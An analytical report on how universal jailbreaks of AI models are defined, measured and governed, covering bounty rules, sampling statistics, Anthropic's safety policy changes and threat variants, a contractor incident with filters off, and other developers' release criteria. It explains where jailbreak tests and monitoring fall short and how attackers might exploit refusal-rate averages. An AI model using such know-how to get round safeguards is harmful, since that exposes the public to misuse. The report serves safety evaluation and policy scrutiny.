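Suppose an attacker pastes the same prompt in front of each of ten biology questions. A helpful-only model averages 8 rubric points on every question. With the prompt, the guarded model scores 8 points on four questions, 5 points on four others, 3 on the ninth and 0 on the tenth. No monitor detects the attack. If the pass mark is half the helpful-only score, or 4 points, the attack succeeds on eight of the ten questions.

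To apply the tests with shorter lists, suppose that the organisers draw their questions at random from these ten and that OpenAI also uses the half-score pass mark.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, written definition | Arguable | 80% may or may not be a "vast majority", and four of the eight answers lack detail |
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty | Not universal, but earns part of the reward | Two questions unanswered |
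| Anthropic, highly effective universal jailbreak | No yes-or-no verdict | Covers most questions and loses some detail |
| Anthropic, eight questions | Almost always a partial success | Answers all eight on only 1 of the 45 possible lists |
| OpenAI, ten questions | Not universal | Two questions unanswered |
| OpenAI, five questions | Universal on 22% of possible lists | Passes if neither failed question is on the list |
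| Timm and colleagues' 75% rule | Universal | Succeeds 80% of the time |

The count of eight also depends on the pass mark. The attack succeeds on nine questions if the pass mark is a quarter of the helpful-only score, but on only four if it is the full score.

Now suppose the attacker rewords the prompt for the last two questions and gets passing answers to both. Under Anthropic's approach, the jailbreak might now count as universal, depending on how much rewording it took. OpenAI would still not count it, although in 2025 the attacker could have won its $10,000 prize for jailbreaks that used several prompts. If the original prompt had instead worked on all ten questions but set off a monitor once, it would have met OpenAI's July 2025 conditions for the $25,000 prize, but not those it set in September.

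### What a short list can establish

A subject contains far more than ten questions, so a list is only a sample. If an attack works on a share p of the questions in a subject, and the organisers draw n questions from that subject at random, the chance that it works on all n is approximately pⁿ.

| Share of the subject on which the attack works | Passes all 5 | Passes all 8 | Passes all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
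| 50% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |

An attack that works on 95% of a subject is universal in the ordinary sense of the word, yet it would fail a ten-question test about two times in five. It would fail a five-question test less often, but an attack that works on only 80% of the subject would pass that test about a third of the time. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five made it easier for an attack to count as a universal jailbreak, while the moderation condition made it harder. Results from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

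The organisers don't draw questions at random, though, and some are much harder to get answered than others. In the bounty run by Sharma and colleagues, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. When an attacker has to answer everything, a single hard question can determine whether a jailbreak counts as universal. Whether that is reasonable depends on if a real attacker would need the answer.

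Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered to get real help. But their questions also had to be safe to show to hundreds of outsiders, which rules out some of the most revealing ones. A developer has more freedom in its own automated tests. For those, Anthropic had a biology expert write 25 questions like those it expected an attacker to ask.

### Attackers who have seen the questions

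Red teamers in these bounties know which questions they have to get the model to answer, and they can keep adjusting an attack until it works. Anthropic reported that everyone who passed the sixth question in the public challenge needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attack developed this way may fit those questions and do much worse on new ones.

Researchers who automate attacks can check whether an attack generalises by testing it on new requests, as Zou and colleagues did with their suffixes. A bounty could ask the red teamer to submit a finished attack, then run it on secret questions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such a step in its announced rules. Anthropic provides its eight questions at the start, and OpenAI uses a "predefined" challenge. Secret questions would suit OpenAI's single prompt better than Anthropic's broader strategies, because a red teamer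 must see a question before adapting a prompt to it. For strategies that require adapting the prompt, the organisers could supply new questions and limit the number of attempts at each.

Secret questions would also help show whether the safeguards had improved only on the eight familiar questions. Anthropic can train on what red teamers try in its bounty, so if those questions stay in use for long, the safeguards may become better at blocking them than at blocking others that are just as dangerous.

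The feedback also makes the tests easier than a real attack. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions, which takes much longer than submitting it to a grader. In the earlier bounty, people could usually submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed. If testers fail to find a universal jailbreak even with this feedback, that is stronger evidence for the safeguards than a failure without it. If they succeed, they show that a skilled person with a grader can find a universal jailbreak, but a novice without a grader might not.

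Outsiders can check little of this. Both companies require red teamers to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. Publishing a working attack would help people misuse the model, but secrecy also prevents independent experts from judging whether the questions were hard or the marking was fair.

### A yes-or-no verdict on a matter of degree

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the requirement that a jailbreak work on all ten questions. He argued that one that worked on only some would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. His objection fits Anthropic's own view that universality is a matter of degree.

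Testers can report how universal a jailbreak is. Sharma and colleagues published how many questions each report answered at two levels of detail. They also combined each person's best answers across all of that person's reports, which is one way to measure success question by question. In a 2026 draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, Anthropic scores breadth by degree, as one of four factors.

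Short summaries tend to leave out these details. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people trying to break the first version of the guards found one universal jailbreak. That matches the verdict in the public challenge, but three other entrants also got passing answers to all eight questions.

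## What does Anthropic have to show about jailbreaks before it releases a model?

Anthropic can release a model without showing that nobody can jailbreak it. Version 2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to argue that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" any model that might help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean that universal jailbreaks should be rare and short-lived. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, commits Anthropic to keeping its protections at least as strong as they were, but turns the requirement for a convincing argument about jailbreaks into a recommendation for the whole industry.

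### The seven criteria in version 2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets seven criteria for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists the company's evidence for each criterion.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | A public summary, with the details kept internal |
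| Defence in depth | Several layers of safeguards, each meant to catch what the last one missed | Refusal training, guards on inputs and outputs, and ways of learning about jailbreaks that beat both |
| Red teaming | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently | A public challenge on earlier guards, and tests of the new ones |
| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to an attacker's abilities | A test of how well retraining the guards stops later attacks |
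| Monitoring | It has said in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | A list of developments to watch, with 30 days to act on a serious one |
| Trusted users | Other controls give equal assurance where it relaxes the safeguards | Manual vetting |
| Third-party environments | The other criteria also hold on partners' platforms | Internal documents only |

These criteria don't use the phrase "universal jailbreak". The red-teaming criterion comes closest, as it concerns attackers who can "consistently elicit information". A narrow jailbreak would not let anyone do that, so Anthropic could reasonably test mainly for universal ones.

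The red-teaming criterion has no pass mark. Anthropic explains in a footnote that a principled one would depend on how well it monitors the model and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. A company that closes every jailbreak within a day can tolerate safeguards that people break more often. Anthropic also warns in the footnote that a model may be unable to pass at all if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could then train the safeguards away.

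The monitoring criterion called for Anthropic to specify its evidence in advance. Anthropic promised to watch for changes such as new public jailbreaks, leaked access keys, or a black-market price higher than its bounty, but for most of these it did not give a threshold.

Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

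If Anthropic didn't meet the standard, its written policy allowed interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those weren't enough, the policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold until it could meet the standard.

### How robust is "robust"?

Anthropic read the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. It rejected stricter readings partly because the policy also includes criteria on remediation and monitoring, which would have little purpose if the safeguards had to be perfect.

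That rules out a demand for perfection, but Anthropic could still have read the policy much more strictly than it did. It could, for instance, have taken the policy to mean that a skilled red teamer should fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. The guards in Anthropic's public challenge would have failed that test, since the four people who beat them needed only about 50 hours on average.

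The claim in Anthropic's report also does not quite match the wording of the policy. The red-teaming criterion requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to succeed, but Anthropic concluded only that universal jailbreaks had become "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain than with earlier models. Even if jailbreaks are far harder to find than before, someone might still find one every few months. Once that person posts it online, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone. The argument therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic does after someone succeeds.

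### Seven ways to get sustained help

In the safeguards report, Anthropic examines seven "threat variants", or ways an attacker might still get significant help from the model.

| What the attacker does | What stands in the way | Anthropic's view in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Guards that are hard to beat; a bounty, outside intelligence and red teaming to spot jailbreaks; quick repairs | The most important threat; rarely possible |
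| 2. Finds a secret universal jailbreak alone | The same guards, and the chance that someone else finds and reports it first | Unlikely |
| 3. Gets a secret one from someone else, perhaps on a black market | The same, plus the risk of getting caught while buying | Unlikely |
| 4. Abuses an exemption meant for trusted users | Vetting, security rules, and monitoring of exempt users and leaked keys | Unlikely |
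| 5. Steals the model's weights | Protections against theft | Very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| 6. Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made available | The same protections, and Anthropic's efforts to shut the copy down | Unlikely |
| 7. Asks questions that look harmless | Guards designed to recognise this tactic | Unlikely |

Only the first three involve universal jailbreaks. For those, the defences largely follow a plan that Anthropic first set out in October 2024 and keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers. Access controls would match the safeguards to the user, and real-time guards would screen each exchange. Slower monitoring would examine exchanges more thoroughly afterwards. In one version, a model that needs little compute would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The last layer was a procedure for confirming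 a jailbreak and retraining the guards against it. Until a fix was ready, Anthropic could adjust the model's instructions.

Anthropic has several chances to notice a public jailbreak, because a bounty hunter, a hired intelligence firm or an employee can come across it. Unless somebody else happens to find the same weakness, Anthropic will learn of a secret jailbreak only by spotting the attacker's own conversations. Monitoring, which Anthropic later cut back, is therefore the most important layer for the second and third variants.

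By February 2026, when it published its first Risk Report, Anthropic had become a little less confident about two of the variants. It called it "plausible" that an attacker working alone would find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret. But extensive red teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and many of them exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might also block an unknown one. Anthropic described abuse of exemptions as unlikely, "though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions.

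One large life sciences company could already have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic also offers an unguarded service on the US government's classified networks to anyone with the right security clearance. In November 2025 it began exempting individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations.

### One day in five to ten

The safeguards report gives its clearest number for the first variant, forecasting that public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. Whether that is achievable depends on how often new ones appear and how long each keeps working.

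Let T be the average number of days between new public jailbreaks, and D the average number of days for which each one works. If jailbreaks appear at random, the share of days on which at least one is working is

share = 1 − e^(−D/T).

When D is much smaller than T, this is close to D/T. D starts when the jailbreak becomes public, so it includes the time Anthropic takes to notice the jailbreak and to repair the guards.

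| Each jailbreak works for | A new one every 30 days | A new one every 90 days | A new one every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 days | 28% | 11% | 3% |
| 30 days | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| 60 days | 86% | 49% | 15% |

Anthropic's expectation means that a jailbreak would work at most 10% to 20% of the time. If each jailbreak lasts ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for a quick repair, the share stays under 20% as long as a new one appears no more than about once every 45 days. But Anthropic also said that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks to months to fix. If each jailbreak lasted 60 days, a new one could appear only about once every nine months for the share to stay under 20%.

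The share also doesn't show how the days are distributed. A share of 10% is about 36 days a year. If those days are consecutive, an attacker gets five weeks of uninterrupted help, which is close to the length of project that worries Anthropic. If they are spread evenly, an attacker with a 90-day project gets about nine separate days of access. Forty questions over nine days is fewer than five a day, so an attacker who saved up questions would be delayed but could still get help from the model.

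Anthropic has two partial answers to this. It expects that any jailbreaks people find will make the model's answers somewhat worse, and an attacker would have to find and learn a new jailbreak each time the old one stopped working. Both are reasonable, but they mean a low share is good protection mainly against attackers who need quick replies or give up easily.

The figure was a forecast, and exceeding it would not by itself have broken the policy. Anthropic thought it would very likely notice if public jailbreaks were far more common than it expected, and could then "consider costly remediations".

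### Finding and repairing jailbreaks after release

Anthropic tested a technique called jailbreak proliferation to show that it could repair the guards quickly. A language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the guard is then trained on both the original and the variations. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into an older and a newer half. It trained a guard on variations of the attacks in the older half, then tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

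Building the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes, and checking it took one or two hours. Deploying it could take days more. Retraining also raised the share of questions the guard wrongly blocked in one set of harmless advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data would fix this.

The test shows that a guard can learn from older attacks to stop newer, similar ones. But both sets of attacks came from the same red-teaming effort, so the test is weaker evidence about a completely new type of attack. Anthropic expected some future methods to get around such repairs entirely.

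Nine months later the results were mixed. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since launching the guards in May 2025. The intelligence firms it hires had not found any in private spaces either, though Anthropic admitted that they might not have got into the right ones. On this evidence, the forecast of one day in five to ten was, if anything, too pessimistic.

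Anthropic had learned of other jailbreaks privately, from bug bounty participants and outside red teams, and had fixed all but the most recent. It said the fixes took longer "than we had hoped" but did not publish the times, so outsiders cannot use them in the formula above. Retraining takes only hours, so the delay probably had another cause, perhaps attacks that needed more than retraining or the time taken to deploy a new guard.

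Slow repairs did little harm as long as the jailbreaks stayed private, but Anthropic had not promised that they would. If a bounty hunter can find a method, so can someone who wouldn't report it, and a slower repair gives that person more time to find it.

The February report also said that Anthropic had "de-emphasized" the slower monitoring of past conversations because it had not found the results actionable enough to make it a priority. Anthropic therefore depended more on people who report jailbreaks and on firms that search for them. Those channels are suited to jailbreaks that people share or sell, and are less likely to reveal one that a careful attacker keeps private. This makes the good news about public jailbreaks harder to interpret.

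The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a related problem in the next Risk Report, which Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), he wrote that UK AISI seemed to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He gave the institute credit for this, but doubted that it was anywhere near the limit of what a capable attacker could do. If one outside team finds jailbreaks that the other sources miss, then a lack of findings from those sources is weak evidence that no jailbreaks exist.

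In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system could match or beat, within a day or two, results that had taken its bounty hunters weeks to months. Finding a weakness earlier gives Anthropic more time to repair it before anyone else finds it, but doesn't make the repair itself faster.

### The contractors who had no guards

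The largest known failure of Anthropic's biological safeguards did not involve a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses this data for training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the August Risk Report, the filters that block biological content did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

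A software flag intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It also stopped the system from recording the exchanges for review, so Anthropic could not discover the problem through its usual channels. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red teamer.

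When it found the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems;
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises;
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

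If Sonnet 5 caught the dangerous conversations, the review is reassuring about what happened, but less so about what could have happened. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and Anthropic's threat model involves dozens of questions over weeks or months. They had that kind of access without needing a jailbreak or getting lower-quality answers.

In May 2025, Anthropic had said that if its output guards went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat that period as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such periods to be rare. By that measure, the contractors had something at least as good as a universal jailbreak for eleven months, though the public did not.

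None of Anthropic's published threat variants quite covers this case, because the contractors were not trusted customers and didn't have to defeat the guards or steal anything. Anthropic regularly ran the same test prompts on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's to check that the guards blocked the same content on each, but this did not reveal the gap. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has therefore raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low.

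In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second incident, again involving contractors. A few of them had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological safeguards. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

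Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind probably exist. Mowshowitz similarly would think, if someone told him they had got past the safeguards, that there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether. The forecast about public jailbreaks came true during the same months that tens of thousands of people could use the models without safeguards, so a company can meet its expectation about jailbreaks and still leave a dangerous model open to misuse.

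### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, while the contractor gap was still open. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for every developer of frontier models. For models that could help amateurs, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. This will probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this wording.

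| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for jailbreaks | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Safeguards are difficult to circumvent reliably and sustainably |
| Status of that test | Condition for releasing the model | Recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |
| Anthropic's own commitment | Meet all seven criteria | Keep protections as robust as the existing ones, or more so |
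| If the safeguards fall short | Equivalent interim measures, or withdrawal of the model | No automatic restriction; Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Public report | Summary of the case for the safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |

The two tests for jailbreaks are similar, and the new phrase is close to a summary of how Anthropic had interpreted the old standard. "Reliably" means much the same as "consistently" did in version 2, and both words suggest a method that succeeds on question after question. "Sustainably" adds duration to the test itself, which version 2 covered separately in its criterion on rapid remediation. A universal jailbreak that stops working after a day is reliable while it lasts, but nobody could sustain a three-month project with it.

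The new wording is looser in one respect. Version 2 required several layers of defence, while the new version calls for restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways of quickly detecting and stopping misuse. Read literally, this would let a developer rely on detection alone if it made a strong enough case.

The larger change is in what happens when a developer can't make the case. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

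This is a serious argument about measures that would be very expensive or that nobody yet knows how to carry out, but it is less convincing for this standard. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that it already met the recommendation on jailbreaks, so keeping it as a condition of release would have added little burden at the time. In the policy, Anthropic also explains that it doesn't promise to meet this standard because attackers keep adapting, but version 2 had allowed for that by requiring repairs instead of perfection.

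The recommendation can become binding. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay release until it has a strong argument along the recommended lines. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

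Anthropic's remaining firm promise is a minimum level of protection. It will keep guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, vet exempt users, and continue to search for jailbreaks through red teaming, bounties and outside intelligence. It may change the details if the measures stay as robust overall and it reports the changes. The earlier decision to cut back on monitoring shows how much Anthropic can change under these terms, because it affected one of the layers the company had described publicly only nine months before.

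A minimum standard set by the first guards also becomes less demanding as attackers improve. A guard that stopped nearly all attacks in 2025 may stop far fewer after people have practised on it for years, even though the guard is as robust as before.

The promise also doesn't settle which questions the guards should cover. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it gave Claude Fable 5 a very broad biology guard at first so that people could start using the model while the company continued its work. The Next Web notes that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during 2026. Narrowing a guard need not break a promise about robustness, because the guard can be just as hard to jailbreak on the topics it still blocks.

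The recommended standard is higher for a model that could help create new weapons capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Even a well-funded expert team should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold for this standard from models that could "significantly help" such a team to models that can take the place of the scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit.

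According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not reach the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to argue that the stricter jailbreak standard did not yet apply.

The phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" still appears in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic says it hopes and expects that its safeguards will continue to meet that goal. It promises to maintain the rigour of its protections, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

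## What do other developers' frameworks require?

None of the safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta makes the absence of a universal jailbreak a condition for releasing a model. OpenAI comes closest, since it searches for universal jailbreaks before a release, but it treats the results as one piece of evidence among several. Google DeepMind asks for a written argument that the risk is acceptable, xAI has set a limit on the share of dangerous questions its models may answer, and Meta considers what someone could achieve with the model.

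### OpenAI's test for release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. In biology, the company associates High with a novice trying to make a known pathogen and Critical with an expert trying to make a new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also meet this test during development.

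The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the "level of assurance" required, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The word "sufficiently" does leave OpenAI a lot of room. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had no pass mark either, but it at least described what an attacker should be highly unlikely to do.

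In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting this framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: containing models during research; testing and monitoring them during internal use; and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical thresholds that month, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry.

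A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. It says the older framework still defines OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

### How OpenAI argues that its safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. Both ratings were precautions, since OpenAI had no definite evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued that several layers of safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release. The bounty for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5 opened a month after the model's release, so its results could not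 have informed the decision to release it.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that most expert red teamers can't judge how harmful a biology answer is, and most biologists have little experience exploiting a model's weaknesses. OpenAI uses both groups to test its safeguards and pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a much fuller argument. OpenAI expects attackers to probe its models persistently for dual-use biological and chemical information. It is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. Like Anthropic's similar argument, this one is weaker for an attacker who lacks only a few facts.

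An attacker who uses Astra through OpenAI's products faces up to five layers:

1. The model has learned to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely.
2. In higher-risk uses, a classifier watches patterns inside the model as it writes. If they suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it.
3. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking.
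4. A slower model that reasons about the content compares these conversations with a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies.
5. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that cross a risk threshold. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account.

The fourth layer also blocks some answers that the model would give, such as help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted life sciences organisations can apply for access to some of this material, but OpenAI still monitors them and withholds the most dangerous help.

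OpenAI describes universal jailbreaks as a way to defeat the layers repeatedly and calls them a "particularly important attack vector". It thinks some probably exist for any model based on deep learning. It says it wants finding one to take an attacker "considerable time and effort", but it doesn't specify how many hours.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new methods. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. Unlike outsiders, the attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI does not report how much effort it took to find each one, which would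 best show whether an outsider could find another.

The specific outcomes that OpenAI reports from these searches concern hacking. For biology, its most precise figures are the rates at which Astra responds appropriately to different kinds of request:

| Type of biology request | What OpenAI counts as a success | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Safe reply | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
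| Both peaceful and harmful uses | Safe reply | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

These results are for the model without the other layers. The failure rate on severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

The rates also depend heavily on who chooses the questions. When SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards, the model refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of the other 17.1% may be questions that OpenAI intends to allow, and SecureBio noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives vary in risk. Still, two careful testers measured failure rates of 0.2% and 17.1% on the same family of safeguards, so a refusal rate means little without the list of questions used to measure it.

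A refusal rate can also change sharply between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the next model that, with the classifiers off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the outer layers made up for the early variant's failure to refuse. But that variant would rarely have refused an attacker who had a jailbreak for the classifiers.

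OpenAI had noticed a similar problem itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but judges that the change only partly made up for the regression. Changing which requests a model refuses also does not necessarily make its refusals harder to bypass. A model that refuses more kinds of question will score better on a refusal test, even if the same jailbreak still works on all of them.

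### Safety cases, answer rates and outcomes

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. One covers models that could give people with low to medium resources significant help with biological or chemical weapons. When a model reaches such a level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve it before general release. Finding and patching jailbreaks is one safeguard the case can draw on, along with refusal training, monitoring and bounties.

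A safety case can cover things that a jailbreak test leaves out, such as how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. But the framework sets no standard for how hard a universal jailbreak must be to find, so the company judges whether its own argument is good enough. The requirement also applies only once a model reaches the threshold. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level for biological and chemical weapons, so its framework did not require a safety case for that risk. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied their stronger safeguards to models simply because they could not rule out that the models had reached the companies' thresholds.

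OpenAI has also taken up safety cases. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce these structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. The paper's guidelines concern what a model might do during training, rather than what a user might do with it afterwards.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a number. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a system is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. This is much easier to check than "sufficiently minimized". Anyone with the questions and a grader can see whether a model passes, and the company can't quietly lower the standard between releases. However, the limit is on an average, and an attacker is free to ignore the 19 refusals and keep using whatever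 produced the one answer.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 bases decisions on whether a model would help someone bring about one of a list of catastrophic outcomes, not on a refusal rate. If the model would provide significant uplift towards such an outcome, Meta rates it as high risk and does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. If the model would uniquely enable the outcome, Meta stops development. This test comes closest to measuring the risk that matters, but it is also the hardest to verify, because nobody can observe a catastrophic outcome without letting it happen.

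| Developer | Condition for releasing a dangerous model | Role of universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | One piece of evidence among several |
| Google DeepMind | An internal body approves the safety case | Possible evidence, but not the stated bar |
| xAI | The system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Absent from the pass mark |
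| Meta | Safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level | Absent from the pass mark |

### Why a 98% refusal rate can hide a universal jailbreak

A refusal rate is an average over all the prompts in a test, whereas a universal jailbreak is the best result of any single attack. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on each of 100 dangerous questions, which makes 5,000 prompts. Three models might respond as follows:

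| Model | Which attacks work | Refusal rate | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One attack works on all 100 questions, and the other 49 never work | 98% | 100% |
| B | Each attack works on two questions, a different pair each time | 98% | 2% |
| C | Each attack works on 20 questions, spread evenly | 80% | 20% |

Models A and B have the same refusal rate, but A has a perfect universal jailbreak and B has nothing close to one. Model A would pass a test that allows answers to one prompt in 20, because it answers only one in 50. Model C would fail that test because it answers one prompt in five. But it would pass a universal jailbreak test with FAR.AI's 75% cut-off, because no attack works on more than a fifth of the questions.

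The difference matters to an attacker who needs many answers. Suppose the attacker needs answers to 40 of the 100 questions, has all 50 attacks, doesn't know which ones work, and can recognise a good answer. On model A, the attacker needs an average of 25.5 attempts to find the universal jailbreak on the first question, then one attempt for each of the other 39, or about 65 in total. On model B, the attacker has to search again for every question and needs an average of 1,020 attempts. About 980 of those end in a refusal, and each refusal gives the developer another chance to notice the account and close it.

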